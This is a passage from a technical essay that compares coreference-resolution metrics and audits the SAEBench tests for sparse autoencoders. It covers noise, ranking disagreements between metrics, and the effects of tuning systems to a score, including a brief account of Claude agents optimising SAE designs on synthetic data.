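| Resolver's output | The same with 1,350 wrong pairs added | 63.39 | 63.31 |
| The same with 1,075 wrongly resolved mentions deleted | Resolver's output | 63.06 | 63.39 |

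The average handles the first two comparisons well, although CEAF alone gets the first backwards and MUC alone ties on the second. Adding the 1,350 wrong pairs barely changes the average, because rises in B-cubed and CEAF nearly cancel the fall in MUC. Deleting errors lowers it, because CEAF loses 3.8 points and MUC gains only 2.6. The output with added errors therefore scores higher than the one with errors deleted. Averaging can dilute a fault in one metric, but the mention identification effect is present in two of the three.

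Moosavi and Strube argue that averaging three unreliable scores can't produce a reliable one, but the first two rows show that this is too strong as a general principle. The average also gives trivial outputs low scores. Leaving every detected mention as a singleton scores 11.8 and putting them all in one entity scores 17.3, while good resolvers score about 63.

They also object that an average F1 can't show whether a system links too much or too little. Averaging precision and recall separately wouldn't help much, because when a system puts every mention in one entity, its recall is perfect under B-cubed but very poor under entity-based CEAF.

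### A tie and a ninth place

Two resolvers from 2015 have almost the same average score on the CoNLL 2012 test set, 63.02 for Martschat and Strube's and 63.04 for Peng and colleagues', but the average hides opposing differences in its component metrics. Peng's scores 0.75 points higher on B-cubed, while Martschat's scores a combined 0.70 points higher on CEAF and MUC. On LEA, which gives credit only for correct links, Martschat's scores 56.10 and Peng's 55.21. Moosavi and Strube found this difference significant with a randomization test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' outputs at random and checks how often a gap this large appears.

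Martschat's resolver scores less than a point higher than Peng's on LEA, and Strube helped to design both LEA and Martschat's resolver. Precision and recall are more useful than the combined score. Martschat's resolver has an LEA precision of 62.9% and a recall of 50.6%, while Peng's has 59.0% and 51.9%. Someone who needed few wrong links would have a clear reason to pick Martschat's, which can't be seen from the average.

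A randomization test works on any number that one can recompute after each swap, so significance tests are possible with the average, not only with a single metric as Moosavi and Strube suggest.

Scoring with LEA also changes the order of the systems in the 2012 contest. Of the 14 English systems listed, the entry called "xu" came ninth by the average and fifth by LEA.

| System | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, entity-based | Average | LEA |
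|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chen | 63.7 | 51.8 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 46.2 |
| chunyuang | 63.8 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 45.8 |
| xu | 66.2 | 50.3 | 41.3 | 52.6 | 46.8 |

Most of the damage to "xu" comes from CEAF, which ranks it eleventh. The output of "chen" contains 1,850 key mentions with no correct link, that of "chunyuang" 1,735, and that of "xu" only 757. Moosavi and Strube suggest that "chen" and "chunyuang" gained from the mention identification effect. MUC, which doesn't have that effect, also ranks "xu" fifth, and this supports their explanation.

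The choice of metric greatly affected where "xu" ranked, but no other system moved nearly as far. The average and LEA put 85 of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 systems in the same order, so either would show roughly which systems were good.

### Disagreement that came from the scoring program

Holen used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the metrics agreed in ranking the CoNLL systems. τ is the share of system pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In 2011, τ was only 0.22 between MUC and entity-based CEAF, and the highest value for two single metrics was 0.56, between B-cubed and mention-based CEAF. In 2012, the values ranged from 0.46 to 0.70. Without ties, a τ of 0.56 means that two metrics agree on 78% of the pairs, though Holen reads it as agreement on just over half of the cases.

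These figures also predate the repaired CoNLL scorer. On the corrected scores that Pradhan and colleagues published, τ between MUC and entity-based CEAF is 0.52 for the 18 systems of 2011 and 0.75 for the 15 English systems of 2012. Holen's values were 0.22 and 0.46. Holen may have compared a slightly different set of entries, but much of the apparent conflict between the metrics probably came from the old scorer's rules and bugs. Luo and colleagues likewise report that their extended BLANC correlates strongly with the other metrics on both contests.

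Some disagreement between the metrics remains in the corrected 2011 results. A system called "song" ranks first by MUC, thirteenth by entity-based CEAF and seventh by the average.

Metrics can agree and still be wrong. Holen also ranked 21 entities from five short texts by how much useful information a resolver had preserved. For the chairwoman Chang Mei-liang, the resolver had correctly linked "her", "she" and "Her" but missed the only mention that named her. This result ranked eighth or ninth on every metric, while Holen ranked it seventeenth because a reader could no longer tell who the person was. This is one person's judgement of a few texts, but averaging these metrics could not have revealed the loss, because they all count a pronoun as much as a name.

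### Why the average lasted

MUC, B-cubed and CEAF are still the popular metrics. The multilingual CRAC contests, which began in 2022, adopted the CoNLL average as their main score.

Convenience explains much of this. A researcher who reports the average can use CoNLL's free scorer and rescored contest results to compare a new system with more than a decade of results, most of which are lost to someone who reports only LEA. LEA is easy to add because it needs no extra data, but it usually wouldn't change the ranking of systems much. The best metric also still depends on what someone will do with the entities, which was the organisers' original difficulty.

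### Four constraints

Another way to choose a metric is to decide in advance which of two simple outputs ought to win, and reject any metric that disagrees. Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints*, proposed four such constraints for groupings of any kind:

- Homogeneity: splitting a group that mixes two categories into two pure groups should raise the score.
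- Completeness: merging two groups that belong to the same category should raise it.
- Rag bag: adding a stray item to a pure group should cost more than adding it to a group that is already a jumble.
- Size versus quantity: separating one item from a large group should cost less than breaking up many small groups.

They checked the constraints against human judgements and found that only B-cubed met all four, out of the many metrics they analysed. The table applies each constraint to the coreference metrics, using one small example. Each cell gives the F1 (or BLANC score) of the output that should score lower, then of the one that should score higher.

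| Constraint | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, mention-based | CEAF, entity-based | BLANC | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.58, 0.64 |
| Completeness | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.67 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Rag bag | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.38, 0.44 |
| Size versus quantity | 0.67, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.92 | 0.52, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.38, 0.88 |

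In the homogeneity example, the key has two entities of six mentions each. The response puts four mentions from each in a separate entity and combines the remaining four in a third. Splitting that mixed entity by key entity corrects an error, yet entity-based CEAF falls from 0.64 to 0.53. CEAF matches each key entity to at most one response entity, and both are already matched to the entities of four, so the split only adds another unmatched entity. On the last constraint, BLANC scores the two responses equally because removing one mention from an entity of five breaks four links, the same number as splitting four pairs.

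LEA, which appeared seven years after the constraints, gets all four examples right but doesn't always satisfy homogeneity. If a wrong entity consists of two mentions, each from a different larger entity, it scores zero both before and after it is split.

B-cubed satisfies all the constraints, but they concern only groupings of the same items. They don't cover mentions that a system missed, and B-cubed handles those badly.

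The constraints also build in preferences that not every user shares. In entity resolution, Menestrina, Whang and Garcia-Molina showed in 2010 that common metrics often rank the same results in conflicting orders. Suppose the key has one person with ten records and five people with two each. Program A separates one record from the group of ten, and program B splits three of the pairs. A scores lower than B on F1 over links (0.90 against 0.97) but higher on F1 over people whose records are grouped exactly right (0.77 against 0.40). The size-versus-quantity constraint favours A. Someone taking a census would also prefer A, because it reports seven people and B reports nine, when there are six. Someone assembling the full history of the person with ten records would prefer B. Menestrina and colleagues proposed a distance in which the user sets the penalty for each split and merger, so the preference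 is at least explicit.

### Auditing SAEBench

Chanin also began with conditions that any good SAE score should meet. It should rise with an SAE's true quality and as training proceeds, give nearly the same result when repeated, differ between SAEs by more than it varies across repeats, and not depend on settings that ought to be interchangeable. These conditions apply to scores for a whole SAE, whereas the Missing and Extra Labels tests check scores for single explanations.

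The audit covers six of the tests in SAEBench. Three are the kinds of test that Korznikov and colleagues ran: sparse probing, automated interpretability and causal editing (called RAVEL). The others are:

- Sae-probes, a later addition, is sparse probing with more datasets and a more careful way of training the classifier.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, so that it can rely on gender to recognise the profession. The test switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back.
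- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several professions and switches off the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others.

SCR and TPP scores depend on how many latents the test switches off. The standard setting is ten, but SAEBench reports results for up to 500.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

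Chanin ran each test five times on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores comes from the test itself. If s is the standard deviation of a score, the smallest trustworthy gap between two SAEs, each tested once, is about 3.93s at the 95% level. This is 2.78 × √2 × s, where the √2 allows for noise in both scores and the 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs.

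| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the target | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
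| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

At its standard setting, TPP needs a gap larger than the score itself. Sparse probing with one latent is better but still too noisy for some published comparisons. In the main experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained BatchTopK SAE led the Frozen Decoder baseline by 0.029 on that test, which is less than 0.035. (The threshold is only a guide for other SAEs, since the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four that Chanin tested.)

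Repeating the test helps. With three runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, although the paper reports 1.6s.

RAVEL's combined score hides variation between runs because it averages two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the rest. The preservation score was 0.736 with a standard deviation of 0.018. If the two scores varied independently, their mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is 0.001, so when one score rises, the other must fall by almost the same amount. The balance between changing the target and leaving everything else alone apparently differs from run to run, and averaging cancels the difference. The combined score is therefore dependable as an overall measure, but a poor guide to how strong or clean a particular run's edits will be.

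### Comparing SAEs as they train

A repeatable test is of little use if all SAEs get the same score. Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and tested them repeatedly during training. The first set was deliberately varied and included BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with either 50 or 100 latents active at a time. The second had four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each of these from three random starts.

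On the varied set, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores on each metric by how much that metric fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and about 1 for RAVEL's score for changing the target. With a ratio of about 1, picking the better SAE from one checkpoint is close to guessing.

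With 50 or more latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs as training went on. At the standard setting of ten, TPP rose for all four, while SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin concludes that the scores make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The trends leave out the first 100 million tokens of training, and in another of Chanin's experiments an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both tests at the standard setting. The results do show that more training can lower the scores, but a decline doesn't prove that a metric is bad. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve at both while getting worse at separating concepts.

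The similar SAEs were much harder to tell apart. For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variation into three parts: differences between the four versions, differences between random starts of the same version, and changes between checkpoints. If the scores were pure noise, differences between versions would make up more than 20% of the total variation less than once in a thousand cases. Only seven scores exceeded 20%. Four were basic SAEBench measures: reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between input and reconstruction, and the share of latents that are alive. The others were sae-probes with one latent (27%), sae-probes with five (25%) and RAVEL's combined score (25%). Sae-probes with two latents had only 15%, so even the best test was sensitive to the number of latents used, which should hardly matter.

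For nine of the 34 scores, each random start produced a different winner. That is fewer than the 13 or so (38%) we would expect if winners were picked at random.

### Checking scores against known features

Chanin used the artificial data of SynthSAEBench to compare the test scores of 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) with two measures of their true quality. The first is how closely the dictionary vectors match the true feature directions, and the second is the F1 between each latent's activity and that of its best-matching feature. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and each measure, where 1 means the test orders the SAEs exactly as the measure does. All the tests here use features common enough for the SAEs to have learned.

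| Test | Correlation with match of directions | Correlation with match of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, one latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, ten latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
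| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either measure. Sparse probing does well by that standard, although its scores bunch near the maximum. When probing for single features with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, while their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting but fails badly at 500 latents. Even at ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

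With 500 latents, TPP correlates well with the match of directions, but it fell at this setting during training on a real model. With ten latents, it rose during training, but its correlation with the match of directions is zero. The two checks therefore support opposite settings, and neither justifies relying on TPP. Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR.

### Why sae-probes did best

Sae-probes covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, each from its own dataset, while ordinary sparse probing has 35 tasks from five datasets. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the noise in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so going from 35 tasks to 113 would cut it by a little under half. If only the datasets are independent, going from five to 113 would cut it almost fivefold. With one latent, the observed noise fell from 0.009 to 0.001 on the main SAE and from 0.006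 to 0.001 on a GPT-2 SAE, but hardly at all on a Llama SAE.

The other change is in how sae-probes sets the penalty that discourages large weights in each classifier. It chooses the penalty's strength by trying several values on held-out parts of the training data, so the result depends less on an arbitrary setting. Such settings can have a large effect. When Chanin changed only the number of examples used in each training step, SCR's correlation with the match of directions dropped from 0.79 to 0.54. Sae-probes made both changes at once, so the audit can't show how much each contributed.

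The sae-probes test is repeatable but incomplete. Like ordinary sparse probing, it ignores the dictionary vectors, so a researcher who wanted to edit a model with those vectors couldn't use it to detect errors in them.

### Noise, or different things measured

Chanin also checked how well the scores agreed with one another. For the four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44, across 30 scores. For the four similar SAEs, it was 0.08, across 17 scores. Even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

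Rankings of four SAEs contain little information. Two random orderings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower three times in eight, so the conflict within sparse probing may mean nothing. The average of 0.08 is more informative, but noise could produce it even if all the scores measured the same thing. Chanin's results from the three random starts suggest as much. When one compares a score's ranking of the four versions from one start with its ranking from another, the median correlation across the 34 scores is only 0.10. A typical score thus agrees with itself about as poorly as it agrees with the others. (Some of this is real variation between training runs, which the scores may be measuring correctly.)

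Scores that are stable and still disagree are better evidence of a real difference. From all three starts, the version with one nested dictionary per step had the best reconstruction error, while the version with two did best on sae-probes with five latents. Repeating the tests is unlikely to remove this disagreement. The SAEs have no single order of quality on the artificial data either, even though it provides a perfect answer key. As more latents become active, the match of activity gets worse for most designs, because latents respond to inputs that lack their feature, while the match of directions holds steady or improves.

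A coreference scorer gives the same result every time it runs on the same output, so when MUC scores "sucre" higher and B-cubed scores "relax" higher, the metrics must be giving credit for different things. The choice of texts still introduces chance, which is why Moosavi and Strube needed a significance test for a gap of 0.89 points.

More runs and datasets reduce noise, but when the measures really differ, someone has to decide which property matters for the purpose at hand. Averaging unlike scores is a poor substitute for either remedy. If the errors are independent, the mean of sae-probes with five latents and SCR with 500 would have a standard deviation of 0.011, more than five times that of sae-probes alone. On the artificial data, SCR also tended to score the worse SAE higher.

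## What happens when systems are tuned to the score

Researchers use scores to compare finished systems, but also to choose settings and sometimes as the training target, so a fault in a metric can affect what the systems do.

People use "gaming" for at least three practices: submitting a trivial output that scores well, choosing a setting because it raises the score, and training a system on the score itself. Coreference researchers have openly described doing the last two. Luo constructed trivial, high-scoring outputs to expose faults in the metrics, as did Moosavi and Strube. Their examples show that such outputs are possible, but not that anyone entered one in a contest. The coreference and SAE studies described so far contain no evidence that anyone gamed a score to mislead readers.

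### One system tuned three ways

*Corry* (Uryupina, 2010) describes a system that entered the 2010 SemEval contest as three runs, each tuned on development data to maximise one metric. Each run had the best score in its track on the metric it was tuned for. The table gives F1 for English texts with annotated mentions.

| Run tuned to | MUC | CEAF, mention-based | BLANC | B-cubed (not used in tuning) |
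|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 59.2 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 81.9 |
| CEAF | 57.9 | 77.7 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| BLANC | 56.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 | 84.1 |

The run tuned to MUC scores 1.3 points higher on MUC than the run tuned to CEAF, but 3.9 points lower on CEAF and 8.8 lower on BLANC. Uryupina notes that its settings allow more links, which MUC is known to favour. So the preference Luo found by varying a penalty also affected a real contest entry. Tuning to CEAF or BLANC did much less harm, since those two runs are within 0.3 points of each other on every metric except MUC.

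One response is to tune to several metrics at once. In *Single and Multi-objective Optimization for Feature Selection in Anaphora Resolution*, Saha, Ekbal and colleagues (2011) selected a resolver's input features with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. They report that optimizing for MUC and both versions of CEAF together gave better results on each metric than optimizing for that metric alone. On one set of broadcast news texts, the gains were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 points.

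But the joint search returned five solutions for those texts, and each reported gain comes from whichever solution scored best on that metric in the test data. Averaged over all five, the gains are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. Two of the five beat the single-metric results on all three metrics, but the paper gives no rule for picking either without the test scores.

Uryupina, Saha and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-metric optimization for coreference*, had to pick one solution for a contest, and chose the one with the highest official average on the training and development data. Its three development scores average 55.7 (the paper prints 55.15), 1.7 points above the best baseline. On the test data the average was 54.3. The test texts may just have been harder, and without test scores for the baselines we can't tell how much of the lead remained.

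### Training on B-cubed and LEA

Training directly on a coreference metric is hard. A resolver typically goes through the mentions in order and links each to an earlier mention or to none. A small change in the resolver's weights usually changes none of these decisions, so the score stays the same and doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights.

Many resolvers learn from fixed penalties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models*, Clark and Manning (2016) started with a penalty of 0.8 for failing to link a mention that has an earlier partner, 0.4 for linking one that has none, and 1 for choosing the wrong partner. They then replaced each penalty with the amount the decision lowers the B-cubed score compared with the best alternative for that mention, keeping all other decisions fixed. On the same scale, the new penalties averaged 0.79, 0.38 and 1. The similarity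 is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the old resolver was already tuned to the score: Clark and Manning had chosen its penalties by searching for the values that worked best on development data.

However, the new penalties vary from case to case. In telephone conversations, pronouns often refer to entities with very many mentions, and the average penalty for linking a pronoun to the wrong antecedent was 1.21.

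Le and Titov (2017), in *Optimizing Differentiable Relaxations of Coreference Evaluation Metrics*, made the B-cubed and LEA scores change gradually with the resolver's weights. B-cubed counts each mention as either in an entity or not, but they count the probability that the resolver assigns to its being there. If three mentions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being in an entity, the entity has a size of 1.8. It has 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.89 links, the count used in LEA.

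The table shows the change in F1 from each paper's own baseline. For Le and Titov, the B-cubed and LEA rows use the balance of precision and recall that worked best on development data.

| Training | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, entity-based | BLANC | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cubed, Clark and Manning, English | −0.09 | +0.37 | +0.83 | – | – |
| B-cubed, Clark and Manning, Chinese | +0.16 | +0.50 | +0.33 | – | – |
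| B-cubed, Le and Titov, English | +0.26 | +0.55 | +0.62 | +0.94 | +0.61 |
| LEA, Le and Titov, English | +0.31 | +0.60 | +0.67 | +0.93 | +0.66 |
| Correct entities, no metric, Le and Titov, English | −0.02 | +0.31 | +0.06 | +1.14 | +0.37 |

The gains are small, but they mostly carried over to the other metrics. The resolver trained on LEA scored slightly higher on B-cubed than the one trained on B-cubed. The last row is a control in which the resolver learned to put each mention in the right entity without using a metric. This produced more than half of the B-cubed gain, so part of the improvement comes from training on whole entities.

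The resolvers don't seem to have learned to link doubtful mentions to anything, even though B-cubed gives credit for wrongly grouped mentions. Such linking would raise recall and lower precision, but in Clark and Manning's English results, B-cubed precision rose by 0.72 points and recall by 0.12. When Le and Titov trained on ordinary B-cubed F1, their resolver chose fewer wrong partners on the development data (1,125, down from 1,207) and left more mentions unlinked. The credit is also harder to exploit than it may seem, because Moosavi and Strube raised B-cubed with wrong pairs by using the key to find mentions that the system had missed, and a resolver has no key when it processes a new text.

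Whether the trained resolvers are better still depends partly on whether one accepts how B-cubed weights different errors. Clark and Manning report slightly more errors after training, 4,966 against 4,933 in English, but B-cubed penalizes the new mix of errors less. The new resolver left 69 fewer names wrongly unlinked but wrongly linked 63 more names that had no earlier mention to link to. This tradeoff is good for someone tracing a person through a long document, but may not suit someone who mainly wants to avoid false links.

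An earlier method produced larger gains. Zhao and Ng (2010), in *Maximum Metric Score Training for Coreference Resolution*, repeatedly gave more weight to pairs that the classifier got wrong and kept the version that scored best on the training texts. This gained 2.4 to 3.4 points over a baseline trained on the same pairs when the target was MUC, and 0 to 6.3 points when it was B-cubed. They scored each version only on the metric it was tuned for, so their results can't show whether gains on one metric carry over to another. They also cite a 2009 report by Wick and McCallum, in which training on ordinary classification accuracy usually did better than training on coreference metrics.

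### Repeated mentions

A system can also gain credit by accident. Moosavi and Strube cite a warning from Luo and Pradhan (2016) that B-cubed credits a mention every time it appears in the response. A system may repeat a mention if it takes its mentions from a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar. If a noun phrase consists only of "she", the tree has one node for the phrase and another for the pronoun, and the system may extract both.

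Suppose the key is {a, b, c}. A response of {a, b} and {c} has a B-cubed recall of (4/3 + 1/3)/3 = 0.56. If the system outputs {a, b} and {a, c} instead, recall rises to (4/3 + 4/3)/3 = 0.89. Precision is 1 in both cases. Outputting {a, b, c} twice gives a recall of 2, which is absurd, since recall should not exceed 1. LEA also gives 2, while CEAF matches only one of the copies and halves precision. The simplest solution is for the scorer to remove duplicates or reject the file.

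Duplicate latents similarly raise an SAE's score if researchers count latent–concept pairs.

### The best of many random latents

Korznikov and colleagues warn that a larger dictionary alone can inflate sparse probing scores, because researchers pick the best latent for each concept. The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose a test has 200 inputs, 10 of which carry the concept, and every latent is active on 10 inputs chosen at random. If a latent is active on j of the concept's inputs, its F1 is 2j/(10 + 10) = j/10. The chance that a given latent reaches an F1 of 0.5 or more is about 1 in 44,500. Among L latents, the chance that at least one does is

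1 − (1 − 1/44,500)^L,

which is 77% for 65,000 latents. Repeating this calculation for every value of j gives the average F1 of the best latent:

| Random latents | Average F1 of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 |
| 65,000 | 0.48 |

None of these latents has anything to do with the concept. If a researcher picks the best of 65,000 and tests it on new inputs, its F1 falls to 0.05 on average. A larger test also lowers the best score. With 2,000 inputs, 100 of which carry the concept, and each latent active on 100 random inputs, the best of 65,000 averages only 0.16. The risk of a high score by chance is therefore greatest for rare concepts with few labelled examples. Trying several activation thresholds, as studies of protein models do, increases that risk.

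### Choosing an SAE by its score

The same selection happens when researchers choose among whole SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues let visitors to Neuronpedia compare more than 200 SAEs by sparsity, dictionary size, design and training time, but say that nobody knows how to measure how good an SAE is. When Chanin repeatedly tested a single SAE, its scores on sparse probing with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.009. If 200 SAEs were equally good and this noise followed a normal curve, the best would score about 0.025 above the average by chance. That is nearly as large as the 0.029 by which a trained SAE beat the Frozen Decoder baseline.

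The choice of sparsity can also change a conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues tested five levels, from 80 to 320 active latents. With 160 active, the trained BatchTopK SAE had that lead of 0.029, but with 225, both scored 0.70. On causal editing, the Soft-Frozen Decoder reached 0.78 with 320 active, while the trained SAE scored roughly 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher levels. A researcher who reported only one level could make the baselines look better or worse. Korznikov and colleagues report all five, though mostly from one training run each.

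SAEs normally train on reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers who report reconstruction as a result are reporting the training target, which can be misleading. *SynthSAEBench* found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to explain what remains of the input, improved their reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. Coreference resolvers trained on B-cubed apparently did not learn to exploit their metric in this way, but this more flexible system did.

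AI agents can now search for SAE designs by score far faster than people can. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which the author told Claude to improve SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and left it running overnight. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95, then to 0.97 within another day with occasional human input, matching classifiers trained on the true labels. Claude's changes included an encoder based on an algorithm from a 2010 paper that the author had never heard of. Bussmann replied that a group of Claude agents had found a different solution to the same task, with an F1 of 0.989. That solution checks whether removing each active latent would worsen the reconstruction.

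These scores measure agreement with known features, so the improvements are real on that data. It is much less certain that they would help with a language model. The post's author suspects many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one artificial model, and plans to build a set of models with different properties. That would be a good test, provided the agents can't tune on all of them.

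### What each safeguard can catch

Held-out data is the standard protection against lucky choices, and it works well for the random latents above. SAEBench has separate training and test examples, so we can choose a latent on one set and score it on the other. But new data can't reveal a fault in the metric. The SemEval run tuned to MUC on development texts also had the best MUC score on the test texts, because MUC favours extra links in any text.

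Held-out data also doesn't remove every advantage of a large dictionary. A random direction in a model's activations may line up with a concept, and if it does, it will also do so on new inputs. This probably helps explain why Chanin's SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing. Subtracting the score of an untrained baseline of the same size, as Klotz and colleagues do, corrects for this better.

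A second metric that wasn't used in the tuning can expose a fault in the first. Uryupina deliberately left B-cubed out of the preliminary experiments, and the MUC run scored about two points lower on it than the other two runs. But the second metric needs to have different faults from the first. B-cubed, CEAF and BLANC all give credit for wrongly grouped mentions, so that credit could be what raises all three scores. The gains on LEA and MUC are therefore the most reassuring part of Le and Titov's results.

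In coreference, a program can produce trivial outputs in seconds, so reporting them beside the results takes little effort. For SAEs, the frozen baselines need training too. Korznikov and colleagues say each SAE takes about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, and they recommend several runs where feasible. The baselines should also get the same choice of settings as the fully trained SAEs. Comparing the best of five fully trained SAEs with a single baseline would unfairly favor the fully trained ones.

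A downstream task tests whether the score reflects what users need. Moosavi and Strube cite an argument by Stuckhardt (2003) that summarising and question answering need a resolver with high precision. Le and Titov's highest-scoring resolver was trained on a version of LEA that favours recall. Compared with their resolver trained on ordinary LEA, it linked 266 more mentions that had no earlier partner and chose 63 more wrong partners on the development data. Its average F1 on the test data was 0.27 points higher, but a summarising program might well work better with the resolver trained on ordinary LEA.

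Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which SAEs performed poorly on downstream applications. A downstream test is harder to pass with a lucky latent or a favourable threshold, but a poor result may also come from the way researchers used the SAE. If researchers try many latents or settings on the downstream task, they need fresh data there too.
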